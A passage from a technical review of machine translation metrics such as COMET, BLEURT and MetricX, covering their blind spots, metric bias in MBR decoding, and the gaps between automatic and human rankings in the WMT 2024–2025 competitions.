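| Numbers, German–English | 90.34 | 92.65 | 91.22 |
| Numbers, English–German | 89.14 | 90.17 | 93.43 |
| Names, German–English | 65.33 | 66.48 | 67.59 |
| Names, English–German | 54.17 | 60.48 | 62.44 |

German–English numbers had little room to improve, since the human reference itself scores only 93.24. For English–German, most of the gap remained. One likely reason is that the sensitivity test used the same kinds of alteration as the retraining, so it measures how well COMET had learned to recognise those alterations, while wrong numbers in real samples come with many other differences. The benefit of adding synthetic examples was largest when they made up 10% of the data and shrank after that, because there were fewer correct examples to contrast them with.

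Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the cause lies in the pretrained model XLM-RoBERTa. If it represents different numbers, or different rare names, by very similar vectors, later training on human ratings may be unable to separate them. They did not test this directly.

As a side effect, the retraining reduced the penalty for leaving the source untranslated from 0.593 to 0.306 for German–English and from 1.449 to 0.852 for English–German. The penalty for a completely unrelated sentence hardly changed. Anyone who retrains a metric to fix one weakness should check that it has not become less sensitive to other errors.

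### Penalties that are too large

A metric can also penalise small changes too heavily. In *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, Huang and Baldwin (2023) looked for such cases in BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET. They started with 19,000 German–English translations from three years of WMT. Search programs replaced, inserted or deleted words, or changed single letters, and kept an edit if it lowered the metric's score by more than one standard deviation without making the sentence much less fluent. People then rated how well 2,800 of the originals and their edited versions preserved the meaning of the reference.

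In one example, "a large pot" became "a large casserole". The human rating fell by about one standard deviation and COMET's score by 2.4 standard deviations. In 25 of 36 combinations of metric, year and type of edit, the metric's score fell significantly more than the human rating.

The search kept only edits that caused a large drop in the metric, so it was bound to find overreactions and does not show how often COMET overreacts to an ordinary change of wording. Deleting words produced a large enough drop for about half of the translations scored with COMET, but changing letters did so for only 10 to 18%. COMET therefore seems to penalise many omissions.

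The two faults combine in MBR decoding, which compares candidates by their total penalties. A metric that penalises "casserole" heavily and a wrong year lightly will favour a translation with "pot" and the wrong year over one with "casserole" and the right year.

### Empty output and the wrong language

Some blind spots are easy to find without optimisation, by giving the metric obviously bad output. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* reports that COMET scores can be unreliable for empty output, text in the wrong language, and translationese, the slightly unnatural style typical of translated text. Among other remedies, it proposes adding automatic language identification, because COMET builds on a multilingual model and receives no information about the target language.

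Newer metrics have similar problems. *MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) tested the WMT 2025 metrics on deliberately poor Japanese–Chinese output. MetricX-25 scored empty translations around the middle of its range for the competition's real systems, and slightly higher when the missing text was short. BLEU would give an empty translation zero. If such a metric were used as a reward, a model whose translations scored below that middle level could improve its score by producing nothing.

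The wrong-language test used 18 text segments with two candidates for each, one entirely in English and the other a mix of English and Chinese. MetricX-25 scored the English text higher in 16 cases, and the QE metric CometKiwi did so in 17. All the older reference-based metrics, including COMET-22, scored the mixed text higher every time, but the test was easy for these metrics because the Chinese parts came from the reference.

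Knowles and colleagues warn against broad conclusions from so few examples, and it is debatable how a metric should score mixed text. But a translation with no Chinese should not score higher. The result for MetricX-25 is more surprising because, according to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, its developers had added the names of both languages to the input. This was mainly so that the metric could distinguish acceptable untranslated words from errors and handle dialects.

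Knowles and colleagues also scored the output of translation models saved early in training, when they still produced nonsense. CometKiwi and MetricX-25 had some difficulty ranking the worst of these models. This matters little in a competition between good systems, but a model that still translates poorly when reinforcement learning begins could get a misleading reward.

### Added content, names and numbers in 2025 and 2026

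The clearest persistent weakness is in detecting added content. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, describe CoDrift, a challenge set of 3,326 items in three language pairs. Its translations begin faithfully and then continue with fluent text that has no basis in the source. CometKiwi and MetricX often gave such translations high scores, but Lavie and colleagues do not say how often, so the size of the problem is unclear. The problem persists even though MetricX's training data include synthetic examples of added text and of fluent but unrelated translations, possibly because a translation that is half right resembles neither kind of example.

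There is less evidence on omissions. MetricX's synthetic data also cover translations that leave something out, but the only omissions that the WMT 2025 challenge sets tested directly were the empty outputs. A metric could handle this extreme case badly and still detect a missing clause.

Recent evidence on names mostly concerns COMET itself. In 2025, SemEval, an annual series of language technology competitions, included a task on translating sentences that contain names. *Team ACK at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025), which examined 13 models on English–Korean translation, reports that BLEU and COMET fail to capture errors in names because a name makes up so little of the sentence. In *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025), three approaches had similar COMET scores, but the one that used Google's Gemini model translated more names correctly.

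A related error is losing track of whom or what a text is about. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) used texts that each refer to a single entity and checked whether their translations into three languages did too. Two of the language models with the highest scores on COMET-QE, a version of COMET that needs no reference, often produced translations that seemed to refer to more than one entity.

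It is unclear whether XCOMET and MetricX-25 are still insensitive to wrong numbers. None of the four challenge sets at WMT 2025 targeted numbers or names; three of them covered gender bias, low-quality output and African languages. Lavie and colleagues tested how well metrics locate errors of all kinds by comparing the text marked by the metrics with the text marked by human raters. The two sizes of XCOMET reached F1 scores of 12.1 and 12.6%, whereas a second human rater reached 47.5% on the language pairs with two sets of ratings. XCOMET could therefore be missing many wrong numbers, but these scores aren't direct evidence that it is. The F1 score counts characters, so a metric could miss every wrong digit and its score would barely drop.

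Developers can already catch these errors by checking names and numbers separately. The SemEval task combined COMET with the share of names that a system translated correctly, using the harmonic mean, which stays low if either value is low. A system with a COMET score of 0.92 would get 0.56 if 40% of its names were correct and 0.86 if 80% were. This method requires a list of correct translations for every name in the test set. Numbers are easier to check because a simple program can compare them with the source. Amrhein and Sennrich used such a program, though it raised some false alarms.

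## Human ratings of translations chosen by learned metrics

Counting wrong numbers and names cannot show whether MBR decoding with a learned metric improves translations, because a translation with a wrong year can still be better overall than the one it replaces if it avoids enough other errors. Google researchers twice had raters mark all the errors under MQM. In a 2021 study, translations chosen by BLEURT had fewer errors than those from beam search. In 2024, translations chosen by single metrics were generally no better than those from greedy decoding, although their automatic scores were much higher.

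### BLEURT against beam search

Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) observed in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* that a model's most probable translation is often too literal. In one example, a German sentence says that an outbreak came "mit Ansage". Beam search translated this as "with announcement", while two human translators wrote "predictably" and "on cue", which the model gave a far lower probability. Lexical metrics also favour the common wording, whereas a learned metric can reward the rarer one.

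Choosing translations by using a metric to compare them with the model's own samples could go wrong in several ways. The samples might be a poor substitute for human references, or the metric might be unreliable when it compares one flawed sample with another. Scoring the chosen translations against human references can reveal both problems. But a translation might score well against those references and still be bad, which only human raters can detect.

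The experiment used a Transformer with 375 million parameters for English–German and German–English. For each source sentence, it drew 1,000 samples and compared each with all the others, which takes a million metric calls. The utility metrics were BLEU, chrF, YiSi (which compares word vectors, much like BERTScore) and two versions of BLEURT. The newer version, v0.2, closely resembles BLEURT-20, the metric behind the hotel review. Nine professional translators marked the errors. These are the results for English–German, where the test set had 1,002 sentences:

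| | BLEU | BLEURT v0.2 | MQM error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human translation | 31.5 | 75.6 | 0.388 |
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.030 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.855 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 71.4 | 2.139 |
| MBR with YiSi | 34.2 | 71.6 | 2.445 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.1 | 29.2 | 77.1 | 1.571 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.661 |

Human raters scored translations chosen with either version of BLEURT significantly better than beam search output. With v0.2, the error score fell by 18% while BLEU fell by 8.9 points, so a developer relying on BLEU would have rejected an improvement. Translations chosen with the other three metrics were mostly close to the beam search output.

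For German–English, v0.2 lowered the error score from 0.345 to 0.272, but Freitag and colleagues do not report this gain as significant. The beam search output already had few errors and scored better than the human translation (0.447), which contained critical errors.

The English–German translations improved in accuracy as well as style. Major errors in terminology or in wording that did not suit the context fell from 151 to 98, mistranslations from 70 to 58, omissions from 18 to 7, and awkward phrasing from 66 to 46.

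BLEURT still overestimated the translations it had chosen. It scored them above the second human translation, 79.0 to 75.6, although their error score was more than four times as high. Metric bias can occur even when optimisation helps. But a collapse like the hotel review was very unlikely here, because BLEURT could choose only from the model's own samples.

### Weaker models and metrics without a reference

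The gain depended on the translation model. Freitag and colleagues repeated the English–German experiment with a smaller Transformer of 93 million parameters and used a cheaper form of rating, in which professional translators gave each segment a score from 0 to 6:

| | BLEURT v0.2 | Human rating (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, beam search | 71.6 | 4.47 |
| Larger model, MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 79.0 | 4.67 |
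| Smaller model, beam search | 69.7 | 4.31 |
| Smaller model, MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 70.5 | 3.55 |

With the smaller model, BLEURT rose slightly while the human rating fell by three quarters of a point. This is overoptimisation, which someone looking only at BLEURT would have mistaken for a small improvement.

The smaller model's samples served as both candidates and pseudo-references, so either role could have caused the problem. Freitag and colleagues separated the two by mixing the models' samples. Candidates from the larger model with pseudo-references from the smaller one scored 76.2 on BLEURT, while the reverse combination scored 73.0. Poor candidates therefore did more harm than poor pseudo-references as measured by BLEURT, but nobody rated these translations.

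For the larger model, a thousand samples were more useful as references for BLEURT than a single human translation. The sample closest to one human translation by BLEURT scored 77.4 against a second human translation, while the sample chosen by MBR scored 78.9 against the same second translation.

Freitag and colleagues ranked the larger model's samples with two versions of COMET-QE. The top-ranked translations received human ratings of 4.05 and 3.44, both below beam search, and some were unrelated to the source. Freitag and colleagues suggest that MBR decoding is safer because it compares each candidate with the other samples, so an unrelated translation would score low. QE decoding can select such a translation because of a single wrong score.

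### Large automatic gains with Gemini

Kovacs and colleagues, who again included Freitag, repeated the comparison in 2024 with Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early version of Google's large language model. They drew 128 samples per source and had raters mark errors in the translations of 400 source segments for each of six language pairs. With MetricX as the utility metric, the automatic scores changed as follows:

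| | Greedy decoding | MBR with MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.656 |
| XCOMET-XXL (higher is better) | 82.3 | 85.5 |
| chrF (higher is better) | 57.2 | 50.3 |

MetricX predicts an MQM error score, so the improvement in its score means a predicted reduction of 0.92 error points per segment, or almost one minor error. In the 2021 study, a real difference of 0.37 points was significant. But the raters found no general improvement over greedy decoding with any single utility metric, and they found significant losses for some language pairs. A sample of 400 segments could miss a small gain, but it would be less likely to miss one as large as MetricX predicted, and a small sample does not explain the significant losses.

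XCOMET-XXL, the largest version of XCOMET, was not used to choose these translations, but it also showed an improvement that the raters did not confirm. Kovacs and colleagues found that learned metrics generally overestimate the quality of translations chosen with other learned metrics. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) calls this problem metric interference. A likely reason is that MetricX and XCOMET were both trained on WMT's human ratings. If those ratings seldom penalise a certain kind of error, both metrics may fail to penalise it too.

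More recent figures show how much the effect depends on the pair of metrics. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used M2M100, a translation model with 418 million parameters, to translate the English–German test set of WMT 2022. They drew 256 samples per source and chose among them with one metric at a time. Each row shows how the scores changed compared with the same model without MBR decoding:

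| Utility metric | BLEU | chrF | BLEURT | COMET | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | +0.90 | +0.58 | −0.12 | −0.19 | −0.51 |
| chrF | +0.09 | +2.05 | +0.97 | +0.60 | +0.55 |
| BLEURT | −1.38 | −0.09 | +7.36 | +2.04 | +1.23 |
| COMET | −0.50 | +0.55 | +3.34 | +8.00 | +4.86 |

Each metric rose most when it was the utility metric. Choosing with COMET also raised CometKiwi by almost five points, four times as much as choosing with BLEURT did. COMET and CometKiwi are closely related, so a developer who decodes with one and evaluates with the other would probably overestimate the gain. The size of the overestimate can't be calculated from these figures, because part of the rise may reflect better translations.

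A fall in a lexical metric is no clearer a sign of whether translations have improved. In both Google studies, learned metrics rose and lexical metrics fell, but human ratings showed that only one of the two systems had improved.

### A seller with nothing in stock

Kovacs and colleagues give an example of a worse translation scoring higher. In a sentence about a seller, one translation correctly had the answer "not yet". The translation that replaced it said that the seller didn't "have it in stock". This is fluent and plausible in a conversation about shopping, but that reason isn't in the source. Two of the metrics scored the second translation higher than the first.

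MQM separates accuracy errors, such as additions, omissions and mistranslations, from fluency errors, such as bad grammar or awkward style. The stock claim is an accuracy error, and anyone who read only the English would find nothing wrong with it. The awkward but correct sentences in Amrhein and Sennrich's examples have fluency errors but no accuracy errors. Choosing translations with a metric that penalises awkwardness more reliably than unsupported content will tend to replace fluency errors with accuracy errors.

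Such an exchange can easily lower the human score. Suppose MBR decoding removes one minor fluency error from each of four segments and adds an unsupported claim, which the rater marks as a major error, to a fifth. At 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one, the total error score rises by a point, even though four segments improved and only one got worse. A metric that rewards the four improvements but doesn't penalise the added claim would show a clear gain.

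This may matter more for a large language model than for an older Transformer. A language model's greedy output usually reads well already, so choosing a different translation can remove few fluency errors but still risks introducing an accuracy error. The seller is only one example and does not show how often the metrics chose such additions.

### Why the two studies disagree

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found gains because their baselines were weaker. A 2021 Transformer made many errors that MBR decoding could correct, and Gemini's greedy translations contained fewer. Freitag and colleagues' German–English result fits this explanation, since beam search was already good and the gain was small. But their smaller Transformer had a worse baseline than the larger one, and MBR decoding made its translations even worse, so a weak baseline leads to gains only if the model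 also samples enough good alternatives.

Their other explanation is that some utility metrics don't take the source as input. Such a metric compares a candidate only with pseudo-references, so the calculation doesn't check whether the source mentions stock. If several samples contain the same invented detail, they raise one another's scores.

Ignoring the source cannot explain the disagreement by itself. BLEURT does not use the source either, yet it improved the translations in 2021, while COMET-QE uses the source and chose some translations that were unrelated to it. The disagreement is easier to explain if the strength of the baseline also matters. A metric that ignores the source may add some accuracy errors to any system's output, but it corrects more errors than it adds when the baseline is weak, and may not when the baseline is strong. Nobody has tested this directly by varying the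 strength of the model while keeping the metric and language pair fixed.

The number of samples is a less likely cause. Gemini had 128 candidates per sentence instead of 1,000, but in the earlier study, 8 samples for English–German and 13 for German–English were enough for BLEURT scores to pass those of beam search. A smaller set is also less likely to contain a translation that scores too highly because of flaws in the metric.

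Only one rater judged each item in the 2024 ratings, so a second rater might have marked different errors or assigned different severities. The same person marked all the translations of a given source, so a rater who overlooked a kind of error would have overlooked it in every version. All the translations came from one language model, and a model that invents details more or less often could give a different result.

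### Averaging ranks over several metrics

Kovacs and colleagues also let several metrics choose together, which gave better results. Raw scores are hard to combine because the metrics use different scales, and on some of them lower is better. A rank-averaged ensemble avoids this by having each of K metrics rank all the candidates and choosing the one with the best average rank:

$$y^{*}=\underset{h\in C}{\arg\min}\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{rank}_k(h)$$

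Reference-based metrics rank the candidates by their MBR scores, and QE metrics rank them by their QE scores.

In an invented version of the seller example, two reference-based metrics and one QE metric rank four candidates. The first metric gives error points, so lower is better:

| Candidate | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | QE metric | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not yet" | 1.2 (2nd) | 0.84 (2nd) | 0.80 (1st) | **1.67** |
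| "don't have it in stock" | 0.3 (1st) | 0.86 (1st) | 0.71 (4th) | 2.00 |
| correct but awkward | 1.9 (3rd) | 0.78 (4th) | 0.77 (2nd) | 3.00 |
| "not now" | 2.4 (4th) | 0.80 (3rd) | 0.74 (3rd) | 3.33 |

The correct translation wins even though two of the three metrics rank the translation with the invented claim first. Adding the raw scores, with the sign of Metric 1 reversed, would have selected the translation with the invented claim, because the differences in Metric 1 are by far the largest and would have almost entirely determined the result.

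Ranks also limit what a candidate can gain by exploiting a single metric, because even an extreme score can only place it first. A candidate that ranked first of 128 on one metric and last on another would have an average rank of 64.5 and almost certainly lose. But ranks discard the size of the differences between scores, so a metric that scores all the candidates nearly the same has as much influence as one that detects a serious error in half of them.

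The raters found a significant improvement with ensembles, which they had not found in general with any single metric. This suggests that metrics have different enough weaknesses for one to correct another. The ensembles also combined MBR scores with QE scores, as Soetedjo and colleagues note, so access to the source may have contributed.

As with combined rewards in training, an ensemble cannot penalise an error that none of its metrics detect. Adding a metric closely related to one already in the ensemble gives that family of metrics more weight but adds little new information.

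Choosing translations with an ensemble of metrics also takes a lot of compute. With 128 samples, each reference-based metric needs up to 16,384 comparisons per source segment. Each metric also becomes less reliable for evaluating translations it was used to choose, so if the ensemble includes all the best metrics, developers have little except human ratings to evaluate the result.

### Filtering the matrix of scores

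Soetedjo and colleagues tried to reduce overfitting, their term for metric bias in MBR decoding, without adding a second metric. MBR decoding produces a matrix of scores, with a row for each candidate and a column for each pseudo-reference, and chooses the candidate whose row has the highest average. They suspected that unusual scores in this matrix often determine which candidate is chosen.

Their method, SVD-MBR, first standardises the matrix and then applies singular value decomposition, which writes it as a sum of simple patterns:

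$$M=\sum_{l}\sigma_l\,u_lv_l^{\top}$$

Each pattern has one number per candidate (u), one number per pseudo-reference (v) and an overall size (σ). SVD-MBR keeps the one, two or three largest patterns and discards the rest, on the assumption that large patterns represent agreement about quality and small ones are noise. It then averages each row of what remains. The largest pattern accounted for 76.5% of the variation in COMET scores and 48.4% of the variation in BLEU scores.

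A little algebra shows what the filter can and cannot do. If the columns of V contain the v vectors of the patterns that the method keeps, the filtered matrix equals MVVᵀ. With n pseudo-references, the new score of candidate i is then

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}w_j\,m_{ij},\qquad w=\tfrac1n\,VV^{\top}\mathbf 1$$

SVD-MBR therefore still adds up the standardised scores from the same comparisons, but it weights the pseudo-references unequally. This can reduce the influence of an unusual pseudo-reference, but it cannot add a penalty that the metric never gave. If COMET deducts very little for a wrong year in every comparison, the scores agree on that small deduction, so SVD-MBR keeps it. In the invented museum example above, keeping only the largest pattern still selects the translation with the wrong year.

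The measured effects were small. With BLEURT as the utility metric and one pattern, BLEU rose from 21.79 to 22.35, recovering about 40% of what it had lost under ordinary MBR decoding. BLEURT fell from 61.12 to 60.11 but kept most of its original 7.36-point rise. With COMET and two patterns, BLEURT and CometKiwi rose by 0.13 and 0.12 points, but COMET rose by another 0.17, so the filter did not reduce the inflation in the optimised score. With BLEU as the utility metric, the average of the other metrics became slightly worse however many patterns the method kept.

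Individual sentences changed more. For "My water heater is set pretty low", ordinary MBR decoding with COMET chose a German sentence saying that the water temperature was fairly low, while the filtered version restored the reference to the heater's setting. For "Do I have to pay any duties or customs?", with BLEU as the metric, the filter replaced a good translation with one that used the same German word for both duties and customs. Both translations had the same BLEU score against the reference, but the COMET score fell from 94.1 to 59.4.

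No human raters judged any of these translations. Soetedjo and colleagues justify this by saying they aimed to reduce overfitting, which they measure by changes in metrics not used in decoding. But those metrics can also be wrong. When translations were chosen using BLEURT in 2021, BLEU dropped by 8.9 points, yet the professional translators found fewer errors. Changes in BLEU are therefore weak evidence that overfitting has occurred or been reduced.

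An earlier matrix method did include human ratings. Trabelsi, Vilar and colleagues, in *Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding using Low-Rank Matrix Completion Algorithms* (2024), used the same regularity in the matrix to save computation. Their method, PMBR, calculates only some of the scores and estimates the others from them. They compared it with full MBR decoding and with two simpler shortcuts, one that uses fewer pseudo-references and one that scores a smaller matrix:

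| | COMET-22 | MetricX (higher is better here) | MQM error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MBR | 83.33 | 77.15 | 1.169 |
| PMBR | 83.51 | 76.95 | 1.370 |
| Fewer pseudo-references | 83.11 | 76.75 | 1.746 |
| Smaller matrix | 83.59 | 76.79 | 1.566 |

The COMET-22 scores differ by less than half a point. The smaller matrix has the highest score, but the raters gave the translations chosen with it an error score a third higher than that of full MBR decoding. SVD-MBR changed COMET and CometKiwi by similarly small amounts, so those changes are weak evidence of whether a rater would prefer its translations.

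## Automatic and human rankings in the WMT competitions

Controlled decoding experiments have shown metric bias by comparing one model's optimised translations with its ordinary ones. Researchers can look for the same bias across many teams in the WMT translation competition. Each year, teams translate the same new texts, and professional raters' judgements decide the official ranking. The organisers also rank the systems automatically, partly because they cannot afford to have every system rated. If optimising for metrics inflates scores, systems optimised this way should place higher in the automatic ranking than in the human one.

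### The automatic winners of 2024 and 2025

In 2024 Unbabel entered Tower, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and used MBR decoding with COMET to choose its translations. Tower came first in the automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that Tower was among the winners in the human ranking for eight pairs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, was among the winners for nine. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that Tower's automatic rank was too high because the ranking used the metric that had selected its translations. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* reports that the ranking used MetricX and CometKiwi, not COMET itself, but CometKiwi is closely related to COMET and that may have been enough to inflate the result.

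The difference between the automatic and human rankings was larger in 2025. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Tencent, led the automatic ranking for all but one language pair. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shy's best human ranking was between first and third, for English–Korean. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won 14 of the 16 language pairs that people rated. Shy was still the most successful entry in the category for small, openly available models, where it was among the winners for ten language pairs.

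*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warned before the human results came out that the automatic rankings "may exhibit a bias toward systems that employ re-ranking techniques" (MBR decoding and selection with QE). The findings list neither technique for Shy. In *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, its developers, Zheng, Li and colleagues, describe training on translations from several large language models, followed by reinforcement learning. If optimisation inflated Shy's scores, it probably did so through training.

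### Trained metrics against language models as judges

The 2025 ranking combined five scores for most language pairs. Three came from the trained metrics MetricX-24, XCOMET and CometKiwi. The other two came from the language models GPT-4.1 and Command A, which the organisers prompted to judge translations without a reference. To put the scores on one scale, they took each system's average score x on a metric and calculated

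$$z=\frac{x-\text{median}}{\text{maximum}-\text{25th percentile}}$$

where the median, maximum and percentile come from all the systems' scores on that metric. They averaged z over the metrics and rescaled the result so that the best system received 1 and the worst received the number of systems. This prevents a few very poor systems from squeezing all the others together, but it does not correct scores that are too high.

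The five scores disagreed about Shy. Each cell below gives Shy's score and then Gemini's, with higher scores better throughout:

| From English into | CometKiwi | MetricX-24 | XCOMET | Command A as judge | GPT-4.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 0.658; 0.633 | −5.5; −6.2 | 0.639; 0.574 | 83.7; 83.8 | 89.4; 91.5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 0.658; 0.552 | −5.7; −7.6 | 0.388; 0.267 | 76.3; 79.5 | 75.0; 84.5 |
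| Estonian | 0.720; 0.700 | −7.3; −8.0 | 0.628; 0.590 | 78.8; 74.1 | 87.8; 90.7 |
| Korean | 0.697; 0.683 | −4.9; −5.6 | 0.624; 0.571 | 83.8; 85.3 | 85.6; 88.1 |
| Russian | 0.657; 0.634 | −4.9; −6.1 | 0.652; 0.575 | 84.3; 85.9 | 85.9; 87.8 |

The pattern is the same for Icelandic, Italian, Japanese and Serbian. In all nine language pairs, every trained metric used scored Shy higher than Gemini, while GPT-4.1 scored Gemini higher. Command A also scored Gemini higher, except in Estonian, Icelandic and Serbian, which its developers had not optimised it for. The trained metrics outweighed the two judges because they supplied most of the scores. The human results fit GPT-4.1's scores much better.

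A language model is not necessarily a safe judge of optimised systems. Kocmi and colleagues note that some teams had already used the same judging prompt as a reward in training. Language models also tend to favour translations from their own model family.

### Systems further down the ranking

Shy and Tower are only two systems. The findings also give the best human rank that each of the other systems achieved and the language pair in which it achieved it. For 24 systems, including Shy, that pair is one of the nine above, so the two rankings can be compared directly. The table shows all seven systems whose teams reported MBR decoding or QE, and eight of the other 17. The automatic place counts only systems that people also rated:

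| System | From English into | Metric-based selection | Automatic place | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommandA-WMT | Czech | MBR | 3 | 5–6 |
| Yolu | Estonian | MBR | 5 | 7–8 |
| Laniqo | Estonian | MBR and QE | 8 | 12–17 |
| SRPOL | Estonian | QE | 9 | 12–15 |
| SalamandraTA | Serbian | MBR | 11 | 11–15 |
| AMI | Icelandic | MBR and QE | 13 | 11 |
| Systran | Japanese | MBR and QE | 16 | 13–16 |
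| Shy-hunyuan-MT | Korean | none reported | 1 | 1–3 |
| Yandex | Russian | none reported | 4 | 8–10 |
| Erlendur | Icelandic | none reported | 4 | 3–4 |
| GemTrans | Italian | none reported | 5 | 1–4 |
| KIKIS | Japanese | none reported | 6 | 13–16 |
| Mistral Medium | Japanese | none reported | 10 | 2–5 |
| Command A | Egyptian Arabic | none reported | 15 | 3 |
| IRB-MT | Egyptian Arabic | none reported | 17 | 7 |

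For most language pairs, the raters also scored the human translation, which can push a system down one place in their ranking. Even allowing for this, four of the seven systems with metric-based selection did worse with raters than with metrics, compared with two of the other 17. Only one of the seven did better with raters, compared with eight of the 17.

These numbers fit the organisers' warning, but the two groups differ in more than their use of metrics. The organisers ran general-purpose models such as Mistral Medium on many language pairs, while some teams entered only one or two. A system with more entries has more chances of an unusually good human rank, and the table shows only its best rank, which favours the second group. "None reported" is also weak evidence about training, because the developers of commercial models disclose few details, and GemTrans and Shy both used reinforcement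 learning.

A system could use metric-based selection and still rank highly with human raters. Algharb, a 14-billion-parameter model that used both MBR decoding and QE, came first in the human ranking for English–Chinese, ahead of the human translation. KIKIS reported using neither technique, but it fell from sixth place in the automatic ranking to between 13th and 16th in the human ranking.

The clearest comparison is between Command A and CommandA-WMT, a version of the same model that its developers tuned for the competition and combined with MBR decoding. In the automatic ranking for Egyptian Arabic, the competition version came fifth and the ordinary model 15th. Human raters ranked the ordinary model third. The competition version must have ranked lower, because its best human rank in any language pair was 5–6. CometKiwi, MetricX and XCOMET scored the competition version higher, as did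 Command A when used as a judge (77.8 against 75.8). GPT-4.1 scored it lower (75.4 against 80.0).

Dialect may be part of the reason. If the competition version wrote more Standard Arabic and less Egyptian, raters could have marked this as an error, but CometKiwi might not have penalised it because its input doesn't specify the target language. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the tuning and the MBR decoding could each have contributed.

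### Why the two rankings are hard to compare

A human rank is often a wide interval. The organisers sort systems by average human score and compare them using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. A system's interval extends in both directions until it reaches a system whose scores are significantly different. Laniqo's interval of 12–17 therefore means that its scores were not significantly different from those of several of its neighbours.

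The reliability of the ratings also varies. In 2025 the correlation between raters who scored the same translations was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, with three raters, but only 0.23 for English–Chinese, with 39. For Czech, one person rated all the translations, so agreement cannot be calculated.

The automatic scores are averages over the whole test set, while raters saw only the half on which the systems' translations differed most. The trained metrics also scored whole paragraphs, although researchers have mostly established these metrics' reliability on single sentences. In the speech part of the test, the source was an automatic transcript with recognition errors. A system that used the original audio to correct such an error could lose points for departing from the transcript.

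Language coverage causes further problems. The organisers did not trust the learned metrics for Bhojpuri and Maasai, so they ranked systems for these languages with chrF++ alone. Shy came 21st for Bhojpuri but first for Maasai, a language its developers did not list as supported. First place for Maasai did not indicate good translation, since raters gave even the best system an average of 11.5 out of 100.

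Finally, the organisers used the automatic ranking to decide which systems people would rate. For each language pair, they chose the eight best small, open systems and then filled the remaining places, usually up to a total of 18, with the best of the rest. IRB-MT ranked only 22nd of all the systems for Egyptian Arabic but was rated because it was among the eight best small, open systems. It finished seventh in the human ranking. Five systems with better automatic scores than IRB-MT were not rated, so nobody knows whether the metrics had underrated them too.

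### Metric interference

*Adding Chocolate to Mint*, written by researchers at Unbabel, defines metric interference as evaluation with a metric that has itself influenced the translations, or with a related metric. Normally, a metric M scores a translation h(x) of a source x against a reference r. Under interference, the translation also depends on M′, which is either M or a metric with similar biases:

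$$\hat q=M\big(x,\;h(x;M'),\;r\big)$$

Interference is direct if M′ chooses among finished translations, as in MBR decoding, and indirect if M′ affects the model's weights, for example by selecting its training data. The Unbabel researchers compared the two, expecting direct interference to distort scores more.

For the indirect case, they trained a small language model on 80,000 sentence pairs, selected from a pool of 10 million either at random or with one of three QE metrics. Each metric's best score went to a model trained on data selected with that metric or a version of it. But scores on most other metrics, including BLEU and chrF, also rose compared with random selection, so the filtering probably did improve the translations. Interference obscured which metric had selected the best data.

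For the direct case, they used a 7-billion-parameter version of Tower and chose among 20 candidates per sentence. With COMET as the utility metric, English–Chinese translations scored 1.16 points higher than greedy decoding on COMET but 3.5 points lower on chrF. Without interference, one would expect people to prefer a system with a COMET gain of that size more than 90% of the time. Scores on CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX also improved, which a developer could easily take as independent confirmation.

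The scores of individual translations showed where this gain came from. When the researchers compared greedy translations from the 70-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models, COMET and chrF agreed on which translation was better for more than 70% of sentences. When they compared COMET-selected translations with greedy ones, agreement fell to about 63%. In roughly a third of sentences, COMET rose while chrF fell. Where chrF did not change, COMET was still almost two points higher on average.

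Harmless rewording could explain some of this disagreement, so the researchers also compared COMET with the human ratings from WMT 2024. They measured how much Tower's scores differed from those of four other systems, and did the same for GPT-4, which had not used COMET. For the same difference in human score, Tower had a larger advantage in COMET than GPT-4 did. The distortion was therefore also present relative to human judgements.

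Language models used as judges showed the same effect. When one judge, Prometheus 2, selected Chinese–English translations, the average score it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

### Correcting an inflated score

The MintAdjust correction estimates the COMET score a translation would have received if COMET had not helped to select it. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, is trained on translations from a system that did not use COMET. It predicts their COMET scores from their scores on four other metrics, chrF, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX. For a translation from the optimised system, MintAdjust calculates the same four scores and replaces the real COMET score with the predicted one.

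Suppose a COMET-selected translation has a COMET score of 89, but unselected translations with the same scores on the other four metrics usually get about 87.5. MintAdjust would lower the selected translation's score to 87.5. This correction requires no human ratings, but it depends on the other metrics, so if they also overestimate the translation, the adjusted score will still be too high.

The researchers tested MintAdjust on Tower's results from WMT 2024. Their measure, soft pairwise accuracy, takes each comparison between Tower and another system and checks whether the metric favours the same system as the raters, with similar statistical confidence. A score of 1 would mean complete agreement. The second column covers only comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro:

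| Method | All comparisons with Tower | Strong systems only |
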